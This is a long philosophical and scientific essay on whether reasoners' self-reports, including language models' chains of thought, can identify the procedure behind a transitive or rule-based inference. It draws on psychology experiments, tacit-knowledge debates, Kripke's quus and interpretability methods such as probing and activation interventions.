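# Can self-reported reasoning identify the inference pattern a model computes?

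## Inference patterns, procedures and reports

A transitive inference is a step from two comparisons to a third. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Most adults draw this conclusion at once and can explain it when asked. So can a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The explanation usually cites the two premises and perhaps adds that "taller than" carries over from one pair to the next. From this, a listener can learn what kind of step the reasoner took, but may learn very little about which operations produced the answer, because quite different operations can produce the same one. Psychologists, philosophers and neural network researchers have each studied whether self-reports can identify the right operations.

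### Three ways to reach one answer

The most literal way to derive "Ann is taller than Cal" is to manipulate sentences. The reasoner holds the two premises and a general rule: x is taller than z whenever x is taller than some y who is, in turn, taller than z. Substituting Ann for x, Bea for y and Cal for z makes the rule's two conditions match the premises, so the reasoner derives the new sentence without relying on what tallness is.

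A reasoner can instead give each person a place on a mental line. If Ann is at 3, Bea at 2 and Cal at 1, the reasoner can compare Ann with Cal by comparing 3 with 1. This takes no separate rule of transitivity, because the order of the numbers is already transitive. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird defended a procedure of this kind in *Reasoning by rule or model?* (1988). He proposed that people build a model of the situation and that transitivity emerges from the model without a rule that states it.

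The reasoner may instead have stored the answer. If it has a table with an entry for every pair, it can look up the entry for Ann and Cal without using the premises.

A single question about Ann and Cal can't separate these. A longer series can. Take five people, A to E from tallest to shortest, and teach someone only the four neighbouring pairs. A rule-user needs one application of the rule to reach "A is taller than C" but three to reach "A is taller than E", so distant pairs ought to be slower and to attract more errors. On a line it is the other way round: if the positions are a bit blurred, neighbours are easy to confuse, while A and E are not. For someone with a table, distance shouldn't matter much, but there is a worse problem, which is that four stored pairs contain no entry for B and D. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and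 Model-Based Learning*, make the point about a learning program that treats every pair as a separate situation. It starts at chance on any pair it hasn't met. (The ends of the series are a poor test, because A always wins and E always loses, and a learner can get by on remembering that.)

People and animals mostly behave as they would if they used the line. They answer faster and more accurately as the gap between two items widens, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, takes this effect as evidence for an ordered mental representation over step-by-step rules. Jensen and colleagues add that animals still make the most errors on neighbouring pairs after tens of thousands of trials on those pairs, which is hard to explain if they use a table. They also describe a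 monkey that learned neighbouring pairs from lists of seven pictures. At the start of testing, its estimated accuracy was above chance on five of the six new pairs that excluded the first and last pictures.

Explanations other than the line remain possible. Both reviews discuss associative models, in which each item merely builds up a strength from past rewards, and Zentall thinks that, with suitable settings, these fit most of the published animal data. Jensen and colleagues compared six learning models and found that the ones with an internal ordering did better across more situations, but none accounted for everything.

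Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne looked for problems that should be hard for someone who applies rules and easy for someone who builds models, or the reverse, and found them in descriptions of objects on a table. Suppose the jug is to the right of the cup, the plate is to the left of the cup, the knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. Only one layout fits, and the knife is left of the fork. If the second statement instead says that the plate is to the left of the jug, two layouts fit, because the plate and cup can swap, but the knife is left of the fork in both. This version takes more work for someone who builds layouts but less for someone who applies rules, because a premise now states the relation between the plate and the jug. Eighteen adults answered 70% of the one-layout problems and 46% of the two-layout problems correctly. They answered only 8% correctly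 on a third type, in which the possible layouts give different answers and so nothing follows.

This is good evidence against one rule theory and weaker evidence against rules as such. Johnson-Laird himself allowed that someone might devise formal rules to fit the results, since rule systems in general can compute whatever a computer can. Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Deductive Reasoning*, recounts another reply to experiments of this type, from Lance Rips, a leading rule theorist. Rips replied that the instructions may have encouraged people to use imagery, and that irrelevant premises may have distracted them. Later experiments without irrelevant premises found the same difference, so his point about the premises looks weak.

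Experimenters can produce this contrast deliberately in artificial networks. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small networks to judge which of two images ranks higher in an order of seven, using only neighbouring pairs. In one set-up the order stayed fixed, and the network also got untrained pairs right, doing better the farther apart they were. In the other, the order changed with every example, and the network had to take the neighbouring pairs from its input each time. It learned to find the matching pair in the input and copy the label, which is effectively a table lookup. Both networks did well on neighbouring pairs, so testing only those could not have distinguished them, but the copying network failed on untrained pairs from the middle of the order. When the researchers added distant pairs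 to the changing-order training, the resulting network answered those correctly but showed no distance effect, so correct transitive answers don't imply that a network represents the order as a line either.

Why would a network that only ever sees neighbours end up with a line? Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, has a neat argument for an idealised case. Number the items $0$ to $N-1$, give item $i$ a score $s_i$, and suppose the network compares two items by comparing their scores. Training on neighbours demands only that each score beat the previous one by some margin $\gamma$:

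$$s_{i+1} - s_i \ge \gamma.$$

Many sets of scores satisfy this. But training commonly includes a penalty on large weights, and if that penalty favours the smallest scores that still work, the solution is

$$s_i = \gamma\left(i - \tfrac{N-1}{2}\right),$$

which is an evenly spaced line centred on zero. The gap between items $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma|i-j|$, so pairs the network never saw come out right, and by a wider margin the farther apart they are. In a small trained network with fifteen items, Singh found that the main axis of the items' internal representations correlated 0.96 with their true rank. The derivation collapses most of the network into one fixed comparison, so it explains why training might prefer a line without showing how the trained network uses it.

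### Pattern, procedure and mechanism

An inference pattern is a general form of step from premises to conclusion. A schema is the pattern written with blanks that many contents can fill. An example is "x R y, y R z, therefore x R z", where R is any transitive relation, such as "taller than" or "older than" but not "is the mother of". A procedure, or algorithm, is the particular sequence of operations and intermediate results by which a system gets from input to output. The intermediate results are sentences for the rule-user and positions for someone with a mental line. The physical mechanism is whatever carries out the procedure, such as neurons, transistors, or a pencil and paper.

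These distinctions roughly follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who in his 1982 book *Vision* separated three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps between them, and the implementational level covers the hardware. Many newcomers wrongly take "computational" to refer to the steps. Johnson-Laird uses the word in Marr's sense when he separates accounts of what people compute in a deduction from theories of how they do it.

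A schema can describe a pattern of inference, in which case it is true of anyone who reliably draws conclusions of that form from premises of that form. The same line of symbols can also be a rule that the reasoner stores and consults, in which case it is true only of those who use the rule. A person who explains an answer by reciting the schema may mean either one. Philosophers also disagree about when a speaker uses a rule and when the rule merely fits what the speaker does.

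### Multiple realisability

The idea that several procedures can carry out one pattern resembles multiple realisability, an older and bolder claim in philosophy that different kinds of physical state can realise the same kind of mental state. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical with one kind of brain state. He argued that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but that their differently built nervous systems are very unlikely to share one physical-chemical state whenever they do. If they don't share one, pain can't be identical with any one such state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

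Judging a self-report requires only the weaker claim that more than one procedure can carry out the same inference pattern. The procedures don't have to belong to different species, since two can run on the same hardware, perhaps in the same person's brain. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* discusses brain scans of people drawing transitive inferences. When the inferences were about individuals (A is taller than B, and so on), the active regions were consistent with visual representation, but when they were about whole sets (all A are B, all B are C), only the left hemisphere showed activation. If people do picture the individuals and handle the sets some other way, then a single species uses two procedures for one pattern. This interpretation is uncertain because brain regions are indirect evidence about procedures. Putnam himself moved closer to the weaker claim in 1988,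 when he argued that systems in different computational states could share a mental kind.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that cognitive scientists can't infer that a model works the way humans do from the fact that it matches human behaviour, because very different mechanisms can map the same inputs to the same outputs.

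The main doubt about multiple realisability is that the supposed realisers may not be doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out a dilemma from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but not in any way that matters to pulling corks, so they don't count as two ways of realising a corkscrew. If two devices do differ in the properties that matter, they are different kinds of device, with little in common beyond the fact that each removes corks. Neither pair is a single kind with two realisations. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the related complaint that defenders of multiple realisability classify mental states coarsely but brain states finely. Carl Gillett has answered Shapiro that the dilemma assumes a contested account of realisation, and the argument has since moved into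 general metaphysics.

In the case of Ann and Cal, the dilemma is most serious for the table. Someone who looks up a stored answer doesn't go from premises to conclusion, so it seems fair to say they are remembering an answer that happens to agree with the inference. The rule and the line are more plausibly two ways of doing the same thing, but even they differ on long series, where the rule gets worse as the distance between items grows and the line gets better.

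This doubt matters little for judging reports, though. An explanation such as "because taller-than carries over" is coarse enough to fit both the rule and the line, whether or not they are strictly the same kind of thing. The fine differences between them are still useful, because an observer has to rely on them to tell the two apart.

### What a report would have to do

A self-report is anything a reasoner says about how it reached its own answer. How well it can identify the inference pattern depends largely on when the reasoner gives it and what it can affect.

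An after-the-fact explanation is given once the answer exists, and most human evidence is of this kind. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer and can read while producing that answer, so the text may help lead to the answer as well as describe how it was reached. The nearest human equivalent is working on paper. In trained self-description, researchers train a model specifically to describe its own processing, usually on cases where they know the right description by other means. They hope the model will then correctly describe processing they don't already know about.

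A report identifies a procedure only if it is true and rules out the rival procedures. "Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cal" is true but rules out very little. The rule-user and the person with the mental line could both sincerely say it, and so could someone who worked out the answer last week and has just remembered it. "I pictured them in a row and looked at the ends" rules out much more, but the report alone can't show that it is true. Researchers call a report faithful when it correctly describes the process that produced the answer.

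People do report picturing the items in a row. In 1968 Janellen Huttenlocher gave people problems about who was taller than whom. According to von Hecker and Klauer (2021), in *Are Rank Orders Mentally Represented by Spatial Arrays?*, participants almost universally said that they had built a spatial array in their heads and inspected it for the answer. They described the array as either horizontal, with the tallest on the left, or vertical, with the tallest on top. The distance effect is consistent with these reports but doesn't require a spatial array, as von Hecker and Klauer point out. A simple network in which each item has its own level of activation, stronger for higher ranks, produces the same effect. So the distance effect supports the claim that people represent an order, but doesn't show whether they picture it. Singh's claim that humans and animals solve such problems by means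 of an analogue mental number line is stronger than this evidence allows if the line is meant to be spatial.

To test the spatial part, researchers needed a prediction that doesn't also follow from the rival, non-spatial account. If people lay the order out from left to right, they should respond faster when an item appears on the side of the screen that matches its place in the imagined row. Von Hecker, Klauer and colleagues report seven experiments in *Spatial processes in linear ordering* and take the results as positive evidence of spatial processes. Huttenlocher's participants may well have been right, but only an experiment designed around their claim could give anyone else a reason to think so.

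People can also choose correctly without being able to explain how. Zentall describes a study in which people learned a series by trial and error, without instructions, much as a pigeon would. They reliably chose B over D, but their success did not correlate with whether they showed awareness of the order in a later questionnaire. Many of them would probably have been wrong to describe their choices as deliberate logical steps.

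### Looking inside a transformer

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, whereas psychologists have to infer procedures from response times, errors and brain scans. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that such details can be informative even if many different mechanisms can do the same job, which is known as multiple realisability. They give the example of chess, which people can play with carved pieces or with coconuts. An onlooker who didn't know the rules could still infer from the matching size and shape of the front-row pieces in an ordinary set that they probably all move in the same way.

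Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects its place in the sequence. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, in which every position takes in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which reworks the numbers at each position separately. From the numbers at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes this process as one fixed mapping from a context to next-token probabilities, applied repeatedly, and argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for it, though one can accept the description without accepting that conclusion.

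A chain of thought therefore becomes input to later computation: once the model has written that Bea is in the middle, everything it computes next takes those words as input. The model generates an after-the-fact explanation the same way it generates any other text. Attention lets it draw on numbers it computed while answering, so the explanation can be faithful. But training a model to produce likely text does not specifically encourage it to use those numbers, because the textbook account of transitivity is likely text with or without them.

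A network's activations are the numbers inside it at a given layer and position while it processes an input. To find out what they encode, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from them. Singh probed Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small public language model, using digits, size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", and the months. The probe was a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict an item's rank, and Singh tested it on items left out of the fitting. Together, the probe and a related measure of how the representations line up indicated some rank order in all three domains, most weakly for months, as one would expect since December is next to January. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the quantity it predicts, so Singh calls these results correlational.

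To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers intervene by changing that state and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The crudest intervention is deletion. Geerts and colleagues suspected that their copying network relied on certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that attended to the matching pair in the input. They removed the second layer's heads one at a time, but only one removal hurt performance much. That head was not among those most focused on the matching pair, which seemed to count against their hypothesis. They then removed all the heads except that one and one other. Accuracy was higher when the other head attended more strongly to the matching pair. Presumably the matching heads could substitute for one another, so removing any one of them made little difference.

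An interchange intervention is more precise. It replaces some of the activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a certain group of activations holds Ann's position on a line. The researcher runs the network on the original story, with Ann above Bea and Bea above Cal, and then on a second story in which Ann is the shortest of the three. They then copy that group of activations from the second run into the first and let the computation continue. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now put Ann below both Bea and Cal, while still putting Bea above Cal. In a network that instead stores a separate entry for each pair, copying the Ann–Cal entry should change only the answer about Ann and Cal.

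However, a network that stored all of Ann's table entries together, within the group that the researcher copied, would pass the same test as one that stored her position on a line. The researcher would have to think of that alternative and design another exchange to rule it out, for instance by introducing a fourth person whom Ann's stored entries don't cover. In some small networks, several different explanations pass every test that anyone has run.

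## Two speakers of a hundred-sentence language: when a rule is at work

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says. He was objecting to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people speak grammatically because they know rules they can't put into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. People with tacit knowledge of a language can rarely say what they know, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, so answering Quine's question requires evidence other than the speaker's own account.

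### Evans's two speakers

Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) describes a language small enough to write out in full, with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence is one predicate followed by one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" stands for John, "b" for Harry, "F" for being bald and "G" for being happy, then "Fa" means John is bald and "Gb" means Harry is happy.

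Suppose Lisa knows this language as a list of a hundred entries, each pairing a whole sentence with its meaning. For her, "Fa" is no more related to "Ga" than "car" is to "carpet" for an English speaker. Ruth has twenty entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining them: a predicate followed by a name means that the thing named has the property the predicate stands for. Lisa and Ruth give the same verdict on every sentence. In Marr's terms, they match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

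Evans proposed that Ruth and Lisa differ in the causal structure behind their verdicts. Both take all ten sentences containing "a" to be about John, so to say that only Ruth has a disposition to do this, Evans needed "disposition" to mean more than a regularity in what someone does. In Ruth, one state causally explains why she understands all ten sentences about John, whereas Lisa has ten separate states, one per sentence.

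This difference shows up when a speaker loses part of the language. Suppose an injury wipes out whatever Ruth has stored for "a". She loses ten sentences, "Fa" through "Oa", and keeps the other ninety. She still understands "F", as she can show with "Fb". Lisa has nothing stored for "a". If she loses her entry for "Fa", she still has "Ga". She could lose the same ten sentences as Ruth, but this would be extremely unlikely if the damage were random, because there are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten entries out of a hundred, and only twenty of them remove exactly the ten sentences that share a name or a predicate.

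The damage may not be random, though. If Lisa stores everything about John in one place, as a network might with Ann's table entries, a single injury could remove all ten sentences, and she would look just like Ruth. Learning is a better test. If we add an eleventh name, "k", for Mary, and teach both women only that "Fk" means Mary is bald, Ruth will also understand "Gk" and eight more sentences she has never heard. Lisa will have learned one sentence, wherever she stores it. Revision works similarly. If both women discover that "Fa" was about James all along, Ruth reinterprets all ten sentences containing "a", while Lisa corrects one entry and still thinks "Ga" is about John.

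Ruth might explain that "Fa" means John is bald because "a" is John and "F" is bald. Lisa could sincerely give the same explanation, since she has all hundred entries and can see by looking them over that the ones containing "a" are all about John. Her explanation would correctly describe the language but not how she understood the sentence. Ruth might instead say that she just knows what "Fa" means, which is probably how it seems to her. So on Evans's view, a speaker has no special authority about which structure she has.

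### Davies's common cause

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general criterion. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, presents it as a middle way between two older notions of knowing a rule. Explicit knowledge requires the system to store a statement of the rule and consult it. Mere conformity requires only that the system's behaviour match the rule, which is too easy to satisfy, because a network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. Davies's tacit knowledge requires the behaviour to have the right causes, without requiring a stored statement of the rule.

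Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Its processing must be causally systematic, which means that when several input-output transitions fit one pattern, a single component helps produce all of them. And the inputs that fit the pattern must share a physical property that engages this component. Davies called this last condition syntactic structure, though it has little to do with grammar. Ruth meets all three conditions, because the ten sentences share the sound of "a", which triggers the same state each time. Lisa doesn't meet the causal systematicity condition.

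Processing is systematic only relative to a pattern. Ruth's processing is systematic for sentences about John, but it need not be for sentences about bald people's relatives, even if someone could write down a rule that covers those. So anyone who asks whether a reasoner "has the rule" must first say which inputs and outputs the rule is meant to group together.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for each input, would fail the condition about shared properties. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for it in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property to engage a common component. His criterion would then group these networks with look-up tables. That seems wrong, because a distributed network trained on eighty of the hundred sentences may well get some of the other twenty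 right, which Lisa's list could never do.

One way to repair the criterion is to let a single physical basis support many dispositions, as a network's one set of connection strengths does. This helps, but if the whole network can count as the common cause of everything it does, every network has tacit knowledge of every rule it fits. The criterion needs some part or aspect of the network that, when altered, changes the cases that fit the pattern but not the others. Another response is to hold that a rule can be psychologically real even though it causes nothing. This allows rules to be psychologically real in distributed networks, but it gives up the clear test that made Davies's proposal attractive.

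### Rules that nobody consults

Ruth's rule interprets sentences, and an inference rule takes a thinker from some thoughts to another. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why an inference rule can't always be one more thought that the thinker consults. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet. Suppose also that, to conclude that the streets are wet, she needs a further belief that whenever those two premises are true, the conclusion is true. Now she has three premises and needs yet another belief to connect them to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she must draw the conclusion without consulting a further belief.

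The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that the basic rules are built into the architecture of the mind. A rule is built in if, whenever the mind forms a representation that satisfies the rule's "if" part, it then forms one that satisfies the "then" part, unless something interferes. Such a step counts as an inference, which they call a bare inferential transition, when it depends on how the thoughts are put together from their parts. For example, a mind with the rule "if X is an AN, then X is an N" goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and would also go from "X is a red car" to "X is a car".

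Dependence on structure plays the same role here as the common cause does for Davies. If Lisa had a hundred stored pairs of premises and conclusions, she would satisfy many "whenever this, then that" statements. Her steps still wouldn't be inferences, because each would depend on a stored pair as a whole.

A bare inferential transition also differs from an association, such as the jump from "salt" to "pepper". According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, reasons can change what a person infers. Someone who learns that bananas are really red and that pranksters have been showing her painted ones stops concluding that the next banana will be yellow. Associations change only through conditioning. Breaking one requires repeatedly presenting the first item without the second (extinction) or pairing it with something of the opposite emotional value (counterconditioning).

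Their best evidence that such inferences can happen without awareness comes from a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then p flashed up between masking images for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, even though the conditional had mentioned both. A simple association between p and q should work about equally well in both directions, so the result favours something like the rule "from p, and if p then q, infer q", which logicians call modus ponens. The participants could hardly have reported the inference, since they didn't know they had seen one of its premises.

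Paul Boghossian adds a taking condition, on which a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it. She need not spell this out to herself, but he thinks of inference as something a person does and can answer for. He also concludes that following a rule may be a basic relation that no one can analyse in scientific terms. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a built-in rule already provides most of what he wants from taking, because it produces the conclusion directly, whereas an association at most happens to agree with the rule. To account for the rest, they add rich inferential transitions, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse. She endorses a step, in their sense, if she is disposed to think, for example, "this apple is red, therefore it is coloured", where "therefore" commits her both to the premise and to its supporting the conclusion.

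They illustrate the difference with a logician who has come to believe that modus ponens is invalid. She thinks that this apple is red and that red things are coloured, and the thought that the apple is coloured occurs to her, just as it would to anyone else. She accepts the premises and the conclusion but rejects the step between them. If asked whether she reasons by modus ponens, she will say no.

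If inference is a bare transition, she is wrong about how she reasons, and her training in logic gives her no better view of it. Her "no" is still good evidence about which steps she endorses, which is a separate fact about her. On Boghossian's account her denial has more weight, because a step is an inference only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion. A sincere reasoner then has some authority over whether she inferred the conclusion, though perhaps not complete authority, since taking can be implicit. But even on the most generous reading of this taking condition, she can say what she counted as a reason and has no authority over the operations that took her from there to the answer, which might have used a mental sentence, a mental line or something else.

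### Kripke's quus

Suppose a reasoner states her rule sincerely and correctly. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that her statement still wouldn't fix which rule she was following. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has made a mistake, because in the past she always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

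$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If she meant quus, she should have said 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions.

Explaining the procedure does not answer the sceptic. Suppose she says that to add 68 and 57, she counts out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, pushes them together and counts the lot. She has only ever counted a finite number of heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further explanation will use more words, each of which has also been used only a finite number of times. Kripke's challenge therefore applies to every finite report of a rule, however detailed and honest.

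A causal theorist can answer that what the woman computed depends on what happened in her head. To compute quus, a system has to respond to whether either number has reached 57 and produce 5 if so. If nothing in her head does this when she adds, she wasn't computing quus, even if her explanation is compatible with it. Evans argued the same way about Lisa and Ruth. Two hypotheses fit every case so far but require different internal structures, so an investigator can look for the difference.

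The reply needs a way to distinguish what a mechanism does from what it does when something goes wrong. Late at night the woman may forget to carry and answer 115. One could say that she was adding and slipped, or that she was flawlessly computing a function that gives 115 when she is tired. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count something as a performance error if another system interrupts the one in question or if the cause lies at a lower level than psychology. Their example is someone who normally reasons by modus ponens but who, after a certain blow to the head, concludes that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow isn't a psychological cause, so no rule about blows to the head belongs to that person's reasoning. They treat limits on memory the same way, so the forgotten carry would also count as a performance error.

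Cases are harder when the limit is part of how the mechanism normally works. A simple electronic adder with eight binary digits can't represent anything above 255, and if it drops whatever overflows, it gives 44 for 200 + 100, even though nothing has interrupted it. We could say that it adds badly, or that it correctly does a kind of addition that starts again from zero at 256. The wiring is the same on both descriptions. We can ask the adder's engineers which they wanted, but a brain has no engineers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that some indeterminacy may remain about which rules are built in, but they don't think this is a reason to give up on the idea.

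Kripke would also object that causes show only what a person will answer, while meaning plus depends on what she ought to answer. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but less so for someone who wants to know which procedure ran, because the procedure can be a fact about causes even if the meaning of "plus" isn't. So the causal reply seems good enough to check a report of "I added" against the rival hypothesis that the person computed quus, which would require extra machinery. It can't distinguish between functions that differ only on numbers too large for the mechanism to handle.

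### Tacit knowledge in language models

Budding argues that some language models meet a version of Davies's conditions. The models' inputs and outputs are text, which has meaning by ordinary convention. She weakens the condition about shared properties. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. On her view, the two occurrences of "coffee" don't need identical patterns, as long as the patterns are close enough for the model to process them in the same way.

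Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which ones brought back the right answer. The feed-forward steps in the middle layers mattered a lot. They then changed the weights of one such step so that the model would answer "Rome". The model also gave the new location when they paraphrased the prompt, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. If it had stored every phrasing separately, as Lisa would, changing one should not have affected the others.

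This is the kind of revision test Evans had in mind, and GPT-J, an early model, does fairly well on it. But the result is closer to Lisa with a good index than to Ruth. Ruth's entry for "a" contributes to ten sentences that say different things about John, while the edited step contributes to many ways of saying one thing about the Eiffel Tower. That may be enough for tacit knowledge of a fact, which Budding counts as a semantic rule. It is not yet evidence for a rule of inference, which would have to work for towers, people and bananas alike.

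She gives reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some changed answers they shouldn't have. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing other places worked about as well as editing where tracing had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't necessarily show where the model originally stored the fact. Budding suggests that the common cause, if there is one, may be spread over several layers.

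Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) conclude in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. They assume for the sake of argument that models have thoughts, and ask what kind of transition takes a model from one thought to the next. By their test, a transition is probably an association if only extinction and counterconditioning, not reasons, can change it directly.

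They then consider ways of changing a model's behaviour. They say that further training on text works like extinction. A model that has only seen "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously" until it has seen enough text in which "sleep" appears without "furiously". Fine-tuning on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages an answer much as an unpleasant experience would. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token, affects everything at once, so it reveals nothing about a particular transition.

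Conversation is the remaining case, and a difficult one for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, followed by a 4, a model can continue with 9. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like conditioning, but they deny that it is a response to reasons. To act for a reason, a thinker has to believe it, and they hold that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. They also consider whether a prompt could work rationally by redirecting the model's attention, and answer that one would first have to know whether inference controls the attention.

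The argument about beliefs looks weak. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Their requirement about reasons also has a problem, because the logician who rejects modus ponens goes on making the inference, so arguments can fail to dislodge even a clear case of inference. Reasons normally change the premises. Tell a person that bananas are red and she draws a new conclusion by the same rule, and a prompt seems able to do this to a language model too. Their fallback position, that conversation can't settle the matter without assuming an answer, is more plausible, but it better supports the conclusion that we can't tell than the conclusion that the model is probably associating.

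If they are right, a model that explains its answer by citing transitivity misdescribes how it got there, even when the premises do entail the answer. If Budding is right, such an explanation could be true, but her evidence doesn't yet bear on it. The two positions are closer than they look, because a link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris that many phrasings share could be both an association and a common cause in Davies's sense. Gottlieb and colleagues leave aside editing a model's weights for lack of space, but interventions of that general kind could distinguish a rule from a set of associations. It would be evidence for a rule if altering some state in the model spoiled transitive conclusions about heights, ages and weights alike, while the model could still repeat the premises correctly.

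## People explaining how they added numbers and solved syllogisms

Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over whether to believe people's explanations of their own thinking. In the best-known exchange, between 1977 and 1980, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people report some things reliably, and that a theory of memory can predict which ones. Both pairs mainly asked whether reports are true. But a true report can still fit several procedures, and this is a bigger problem for syllogisms than for addition.

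### Plausible causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

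These people were wrong about a cause of their choice, but they may not have been wrong about the steps they took. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have a habit of looking along the row and holding off on choosing items they see early. Someone who did this might have compared the third pair with the fourth, thought the fourth felt smoother, and stopped. "It felt smoother" would then be a true report of the comparison that settled the choice, even though the order of looking explains why the fourth pair was chosen.

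In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things such as a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight cues, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked about the pairs specifically, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports had little to do with the pairs' real influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for at least one word the number of people who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pair had probably influenced.

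Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at what happened. On this account, people are often right because plausible causes are often the real ones.

If so, outsiders should be able to explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The files varied in five ways, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, who had not seen a file, guessed how such details would affect their ratings. The experimenters calculated the real effects by comparing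 average ratings with and without each detail.

For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy is not good evidence of self-knowledge. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the real effects, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Readers and outsiders agreed with each other on all four ratings (0.77 to 0.99), probably because they relied on the same common-sense theories.

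Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description of the situation. "Taller-than carries over" fails this standard, because anyone who knows what "taller" means could say the same about anyone else's answer. The standard seems right to me as a test of privileged access, but it's too strict as a test of whether a report is useful. Someone who accurately reports that she counted on her fingers has told us how she added, even if an observer could have told us too.

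The job-applicant data are also less decisive than they look. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. They also accepted that their studies couldn't rule out that people are sometimes accurate, for instance when an experimenter has coached them to pay attention to a process and interrupts them in the middle of it.

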